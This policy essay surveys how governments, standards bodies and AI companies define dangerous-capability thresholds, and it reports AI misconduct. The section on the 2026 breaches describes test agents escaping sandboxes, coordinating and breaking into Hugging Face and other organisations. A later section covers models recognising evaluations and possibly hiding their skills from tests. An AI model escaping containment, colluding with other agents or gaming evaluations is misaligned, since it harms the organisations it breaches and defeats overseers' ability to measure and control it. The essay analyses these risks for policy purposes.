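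Control over the tests is also uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. There is no record that Canada did either, and Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

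If the network adopted a threshold under this arrangement, a few institutes would in practice decide which models had crossed it. Kenyan officials might know that a model helps scammers in Kiswahili but be unable to run the official test themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it lead at least one part of an exercise.

The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the network. Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), have continued on a smaller scale with a joint evaluation of how agents mishandle sensitive data during ordinary use.

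### The network drops "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The renaming followed UK-led calls to abandon the old name, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo that the network needed to realign its priorities because AI was advancing so quickly.

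In early 2026 the network's members listed eight points of agreement, which UK AISI published in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their tests repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They left open whether an evaluation should use a "risk model" (their term for something close to a threat model), which is a large gap for anyone who wants to turn a test score into a threshold.

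NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, followed in July. It builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators who run automated tests. For instance, it recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows evaluators to word the questions differently for each model when measuring its best performance.

The guidance doesn't cover human uplift studies, red-teaming, expert assessment or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to other sources for most advice on agents. Developers need these methods for their hardest decisions about biology and hacking. The network had good reasons to start with simple tests, since a shared threshold is of little use if countries can't measure the same thing. But the members have not yet returned to the question the ministers asked in Seoul. They plan to work on agents next,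 according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How formal standards bodies work

Countries could also write a shared threshold into a formal standard. The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both private organisations made up of national members. On their joint AI committee, SC 42, each national delegation has an equal vote.

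A project begins when a member proposes it. Experts write a working draft, the committee revises it, and national bodies comment and vote on later drafts before publication. Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, even if not everyone agrees. The process usually takes about three years.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies several drawbacks of international standards for frontier AI. SC 42 can't set its own agenda, because it responds to its members' proposals. Committees typically revise a standard only every five years, although they can start sooner. Most standards are also behind a paywall. If a country had proposed a standard on biological thresholds just after the Seoul summit, it would have been published in about mid-2027 and had its first regular revision in 2032.

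By 2024 SC 42 had published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. A developer could use the risk management guidance to organise its safety framework, but would still have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. No ISO or IEC standard seems to set a threshold for a dangerous capability. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunication agency issued a joint statement on AI standards. Its commitments include paying more attention to social questions and human rights (ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025)).

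Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national organisations. Their standards can have more legal weight than international ones, because a company can follow an officially recognised one to show that it complies with the matching part of EU law. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The request concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment tools and didn't cover the systemic risks of general-purpose models. For dangerous capabilities, developers can follow the EU code of practice instead.

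### Three routes to a standard

The 2024 paper on safety institutes proposed three routes to international standards, which countries could use at the same time.

| Who would take part | Strengths and weaknesses | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, and the EU | Fast and expert, but with low legitimacy because few countries take part | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
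| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Expert, with medium speed and legitimacy | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | High legitimacy, but slow and with less expertise | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

The first route was the obvious one for thresholds, since those countries have similar values and accept similar levels of risk. The network of institutes has almost the same members. It published its first guidance reasonably quickly, 20 months after it was founded, but it worked on testing methods rather than thresholds. So slow procedures can't be the main reason no standard for dangerous capabilities exists. The governments that could have moved quickly hadn't decided what such a standard should contain.

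The second route has produced no joint standard. The nearest equivalent is an unofficial working group, set up by NTI and Concordia AI, that brings together Chinese and Western evaluators.

### The Chinese lists

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework is non-binding guidance. It covers a much wider range of problems than an American company's list, including poor training data, leaks of personal information and misleading content.

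Some of the framework's entries are very close to Western ones. The 2024 edition includes the risk that AI will reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and President Biden's 2023 executive order describes almost the same risk. The framework also covers AI-enabled cyberattacks and a future loss of control, in which AI systems might acquire resources and copy themselves.

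In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework that looks more like those of Western developers. It has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It mainly covers cyber-offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. These nearly match the four risks that every signatory of the EU code's safety chapter must assess, although the EU's weapons category is broader.

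The similarity between the Chinese and Western lists is encouraging, but the experts who wrote them have largely read one another's work, so they may not have identified the same dangers independently. Concordia AI works closely with researchers abroad, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that a set of Chinese AI safety commitments reflects the promises the companies made in Seoul.

Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation invited more than 20 specialists from over six countries to a workshop in Singapore on 3 December 2024. Concordia AI's summary, which not every participant necessarily endorsed, favours clear thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies and risk assessors would set the thresholds after consulting experts and government authorities.

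But the summary also says it may be too early for formal testing standards, because evaluators might still learn from different approaches. It describes perceptions of risk around the world as compatible, but says a single classification of risks remains difficult. The participants worried that harsh penalties would discourage companies from reporting incidents. They suggested rewards for openness, such as certification or easier access to capital.

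China is also helping to build a new forum. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026) by Nemko Digital, a company that sells compliance services. The organization could give countries outside the network of institutes a place to discuss AI rules, but the two groups could also end up writing different rules.

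### Do the United States and China agree on the gravest risks?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, argues that the two countries agree on the most serious dangers from AI. It promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and lists four risks that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI systems that their operators can't control.

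According to the article, governments are also converging on how to deal with these risks. Several official texts, including TC260's framework and a draft bill in the US Congress, use about 10^26 training operations to mark the most powerful models. The Shanghai laboratory requires tests for extreme risks before release, and the Trump administration created a voluntary review. The article proposes that countries adopt a compute range of 10^26 to 10^27 operations and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

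The claim is strongest for biological weapons, which appear on nearly every list and could kill people in both countries. It is weakest for persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its list in 2025 and the American state laws leave out. The federal threshold also excludes persuasion, since it covers only cyber capabilities. The article acknowledges that loss of control is the most debated of the four.

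There is also less agreement on procedures than there appears to be. A compute threshold is only a first filter, and the EU's is a tenth of California's. The article overstates what California's law requires, since developers must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The American and Chinese governments both want to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, but neither wants to give them up. The NSA has used versions of Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The two countries may therefore reach an agreement that covers terrorists but not their own conduct. The ministers in Seoul similarly limited their entry on weapons to non-state actors.

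Official talks between the United States and China have started from this narrow area of agreement. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (GCSP). On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

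The warning channel is progress, since it could help in an emergency even if the two governments never agree on a list. But they don't seem to have published a shared threshold or a definition of the incidents the channel is for. Without a definition, each side may expect warnings about events that the other considers too minor to report.

### What the two sides can safely discuss

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe two risks of talks about dangerous capabilities. A participant might share knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful offensive or dual-use systems. They might also reveal how capable a country's systems are, which could show a rival where to attack or what to develop next. Guest and Williams wrote about unofficial meetings between private experts, but the same risks apply when officials talk.

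Even safety research can be sensitive. Training a model on human feedback makes it easier to control, for example, but also more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. Guest and Williams therefore recommend topics that don't require secret technical details:

- lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and national regulation
- possible routes to an AI catastrophe
- "red lines" that no developer should cross
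- rules for how to conduct rigorous safety tests
- technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned model evade oversight.

The last item, testing whether a model deceives its developers, is the only kind of capability test whose details they suggest sharing. Details of a test for hacking or weapons skills could show a rival how to build those skills, whereas both sides benefit if developers can detect deception.

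According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI institute similarly holds that evaluators publishing an evaluation should disclose its purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as CBRN and cyber datasets or techniques for breaking safeguards.

Two delegations could use these rules to agree that no company should release a model able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. They could do so without revealing their test questions or any model's score. Agreeing on an exact threshold would be harder, because if one side proposed a level of hacking skill and the other objected that it was too low, the first might conclude that the other already had a model above that level. Outside experts could reduce this problem by proposing thresholds based on models that anyone can test.

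The incident channel raises the same difficulty more urgently. A government that warns of an escaped model also admits that one of its developers built a model able to escape. Governments sometimes reveal capabilities on purpose, and Guest and Williams point to historical cases in which openness about military capabilities made relations more stable. A warning could also include only what the other side needs to defend itself, such as which systems are under attack and how to block the model's access, and leave out how the developer trained the model.

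## Where the lists agree and how they have held up

Six of the lists described so far are precise enough to compare entry by entry. For each company, the table uses its own safety framework: OpenAI's from April 2025, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026. The last column covers President Trump's June 2026 order.

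| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | California SB 53 | 2026 US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber attack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Research only | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Tracked level | Yes | Yes | No |
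| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of risk | No | No |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination | No | No | No | Signatories must consider it | No | No |

"Research only" means OpenAI studies the capability but has set no threshold for it. A "tracked level" is a lower kind of threshold that Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026 for risks that are significant but not severe. The tracked level in the table concerns stealth and situational awareness.

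None of the seven dangers appears on all six lists. Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control come closest, and each appear in some form on five. These three are an obvious core because weapons and cyberattacks can do enormous damage quickly, and a model that escapes control could defeat the safeguards against the other dangers.

But the people who wrote these lists had read one another's work, as had the people who wrote the Chinese and Western lists. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Google DeepMind's framework refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

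### Similar entries, different thresholds

Two companies can track the same danger but define it very differently, and automated AI research is the clearest case. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for progress to run at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the research.

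The difference is larger than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. At five times the rate, the gain would be 9^5, or about 59,000 times. The companies don't measure progress in exactly the same way, but Anthropic's threshold should be reached far earlier.

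The acceleration part of the threshold might also fail to trigger when it should. Anthropic clarified in July that it wouldn't count a steady overall pace as acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that the trend could just be continuing. AI could then be responsible for most of the progress without crossing this part of the threshold, though a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would cross the threshold another way. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

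### Why the lists differ

The lists differ partly because they set different bars for how severe a harm must be. Anthropic's policy covers only the most extreme outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while California's definition starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic's high bar for severity is a likely reason its policy has no cyber threshold, though the policy includes no explanation. Anthropic still held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking skills. A company can act on a danger that isn't on its list, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment it hasn't made.

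What a company lists also depends on the intended reader. OpenAI has a separate document for regulators that uses California's figures and adds loss of control and manipulation, and Anthropic has a similar document. A "No" in the table therefore doesn't always mean that the company ignores the danger.

A listed capability may also lack a usable threshold. In its document for regulators, OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. Its CBRN tiers describe no specific nuclear capability above the lowest level. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except for the parts on AI self-improvement.

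Other gaps follow from who was responsible for what. A panic about software flaws led to the US order, and agencies that protect networks carried it out. The EU code leaves discrimination off its mandatory list partly because other laws deal with it. All three companies can watch AI research being automated in their own offices, which may be why they track it and neither American law in the table does.

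### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

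OpenAI anticipated this kind of event fairly well in its list. The cyber entry included the risk that a model might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and the research categories included undermining safeguards. But the company applied its protections too narrowly. At the High cyber level, it required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

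The other lists fit less well:

- Anthropic's entry on misaligned AI concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Breaking into a few organisations probably falls short of that, and the policy has no cyber threshold to catch it instead.
- Google DeepMind treats cyber as a form of misuse, in which a person exploits the model. It requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases.
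- The EU code lists both cyber offence and loss of control, but it may not reach a model that the company hasn't released.
- California's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, but only where they could cause deaths or damage on a very large scale, and its incident reports mostly depend on actual harm.
- The US order covers advanced hacking skill, but its review comes just before release.

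Most of the lists included hacking, and several included loss of control. The working groups mostly assumed that the danger would begin when someone used the model, but these agents did damage while developers were still testing them.

Hardly any of the lists included coordination among many agents. None of the three companies has a category for it. OpenAI comes closest by giving "colluding with oversight models" as one example of undermining safeguards, but that describes a model conspiring with the model that oversees it, not hundreds of agents working together. The EU code lists colluding with other AI models as a possible source of risk, but not as a risk in its own right.

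The omission matters because testers often examine one agent at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment on each run. A tester who watches 100 runs will probably see no escapes. If 1,200 agents each try once, independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. On average only about one gets out, but if the agents can communicate, a single success may be enough to let all the others out too. Testing one agent alone can't detect this effect of communication.

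### What experts expected of AI in biology

Most of these lists rest on expert judgement about what models will soon be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that judgement in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

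The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the institute asked specialists to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. It fell to about 0.4% when they also assumed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on AI models.

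At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. That would easily justify an entry on a list by the standards of the company frameworks. The experts' lower figure with safeguards suggests they didn't consider the danger inevitable.

Most of them thought AI wouldn't reach that level on the virology test until after 2030. The institute tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it.

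When the experts imagined a model that could pass the test, they may have pictured the far more capable systems of the 2030s, so their answers don't establish that the true risk jumped to 1.5% that spring. The trial with 153 novices that summer is another reason for doubt, since it found no clear benefit from AI in a real laboratory.

The result undermines a common reason for leaving a capability off a list, which is that experts think it is years away. The experts in this case were wrong by at least five years about when AI would acquire a skill in their own field, and tests that already existed could have shown them the error. One wrong forecast doesn't show that experts always underestimate AI, but it is a good reason to test early.

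Estimates of the risk itself are much harder to check. The chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would do little to show which estimate is right, so list-makers will have to keep relying on expert opinion for the risk, which is the number that matters most.

### A finding about persuasion

Only two of the six lists include manipulation, yet AI has beaten skilled people directly in this area. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in June 2026 that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, preprint).

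The four lists without manipulation may still be right, because talking someone into a donation falls far short of swinging an election or causing mass deaths. Google DeepMind's entry on manipulation sets a much higher standard than winning an argument. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

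The study weakens the claim that manipulation is too vague to test. Researchers can compare a model with skilled humans and count donations, a more direct measure than most biological tests provide. Google DeepMind has also developed evaluations with human participants. The harm may come mainly from scale, because a campaign can employ a limited number of good canvassers but could run millions of conversations with a model that outperforms them.

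OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025 because it didn't meet the company's criteria. In its document for regulators, OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This is partly right for influence operations, because investigators can look for networks of fake accounts. It is less convincing for a persuasive model that talks to each person privately, because no single conversation has to look suspicious.

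OpenAI also relies on rules for how its models behave. Under the October 2026 revision, models should help users make their own decisions, but the company said its current models don't yet fully follow the rules (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

### When the tests stop working

Even a well-chosen list entry is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached the entry's threshold, and that has become harder in several ways.

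Models can recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. They scored each model on how well it told them apart, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

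A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking would get a misleadingly good result, and one that hides its skills could stay below a threshold. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will do either. Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommended standard on misaligned AI, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Under OpenAI's regulatory framework, a model reaches the second loss-of-control tier when it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, which would also make it hard to identify through evaluations.

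Companies can get around this problem for automated AI research. Google DeepMind can look at how much its models speed up its own work, in addition to running tests. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than it does to automate AI research. This approach wouldn't work for biological weapons, because it would mean waiting for attacks to learn what a model can do.

Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

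This is a particular problem for the quick automated tests that companies run before most releases. According to OpenAI, a low score on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Once every new model gets a high score on a test of basic virology questions, for example, the test can no longer help rule this out, and the company has to turn to slower evidence such as expert red-teaming.

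In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. The company says it has treated models as over a threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. Anthropic made a related change in October 2024, replacing tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

Putting the burden of proof on developers is sensible because it gives them a reason to build good tests. A company whose tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one has to add safeguards it may not need. But this works only if the company actually adds them whenever its tests are inconclusive. OpenAI says it has done this out of caution, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

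Google DeepMind has more room to adjust. It sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be nearing a critical level. If a model reaches one but the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold. This could be a reasonable response to a test that has become too easy or a way to avoid an inconvenient warning, and outsiders would need to see the evidence to know which.

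### The case for keeping lists

The best reason to keep the lists despite these failures is that they force a company to say, before it has a valuable product to release, what would make it stop. When OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level, people outside the company could read the definition and ask whether OpenAI was taking the steps it had promised, instead of relying only on its assurance that it was being careful.

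A list also makes omissions visible, such as the absence of coordination among agents. Researchers can use the entries to decide which tests are worth building, even though the tests become less useful over time. The virology test that exposed the experts' mistake is an example of what this work can produce.

The failures do show that a list shouldn't be the only protection. Someone has to look for dangers that aren't on it, and some safeguards should apply to every capable model whatever its test results. For example, a developer can secure its test environment before measuring how well a model can hack.

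### Safety cases

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is a more ambitious alternative to fixed thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI training. It acknowledged that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

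The first version of Anthropic's policy required particular safeguards at each capability level, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models, their safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

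This approach can cover unexpected dangers such as coordinating agents, because an honest argument has to address any serious danger, listed or not. But the quality of an argument is harder to judge than a test score. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and it would prefer that third parties decide. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate.

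Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an independent researcher would consider important. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has found hard to define. The company's firmest promises to delay a model also depend on that threshold. They apply when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures.

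Anthropic's open-ended arguments still depend on a list of four entries, and each Risk Report must address at least these four. If a company defines an entry wrongly, it can end up with no outside review and no duty to delay, however good its arguments are elsewhere.

### Learning from incidents

Developers can also update their safeguards when something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and announced that it would extend its framework.

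The new monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they can't. This is far better than no monitoring, but agents work fast enough to do a lot in an hour.

Incidents provide stronger evidence than a committee can. Before July 2026, a warning about hundreds of agents organising an attack might have sounded fanciful. But a company can learn only from incidents that it notices and survives. Learning from incidents suits hacking, where small breaches are common and usually repairable, but nobody should wait for a pandemic to find out where a biological threshold belongs. Other developers learn little if the company keeps the details to itself.

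### Limits on compute or capability

The last alternative is to limit how powerful models become, whatever their skills. The simplest version would be a cap on training compute. Existing laws use compute only to decide which developers have duties, but a government could forbid training above some amount until developers had better safeguards. Compute is easy to check but is a crude measure of how powerful a model is, so the government would have to lower the cap as training methods improved.

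On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past a limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

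Altman and Brockman suggested comparing models by perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training.

Perplexity can miss gains in dangerous capabilities. Reinforcement learning trains models to complete tasks, so it can make an agent much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same material in the same way, and keep that material out of their training data.

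Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause in training as a reason for common standards. The point is fair, since a company that stops alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. That disadvantage also gives OpenAI an interest in limits that bind its rivals. A general limit would at least cover abilities that nobody had thought to list, including coordination among agents. But developers would still have to show that their monitoring works, which would require tests that their models can't recognise and that still work as the models improve.
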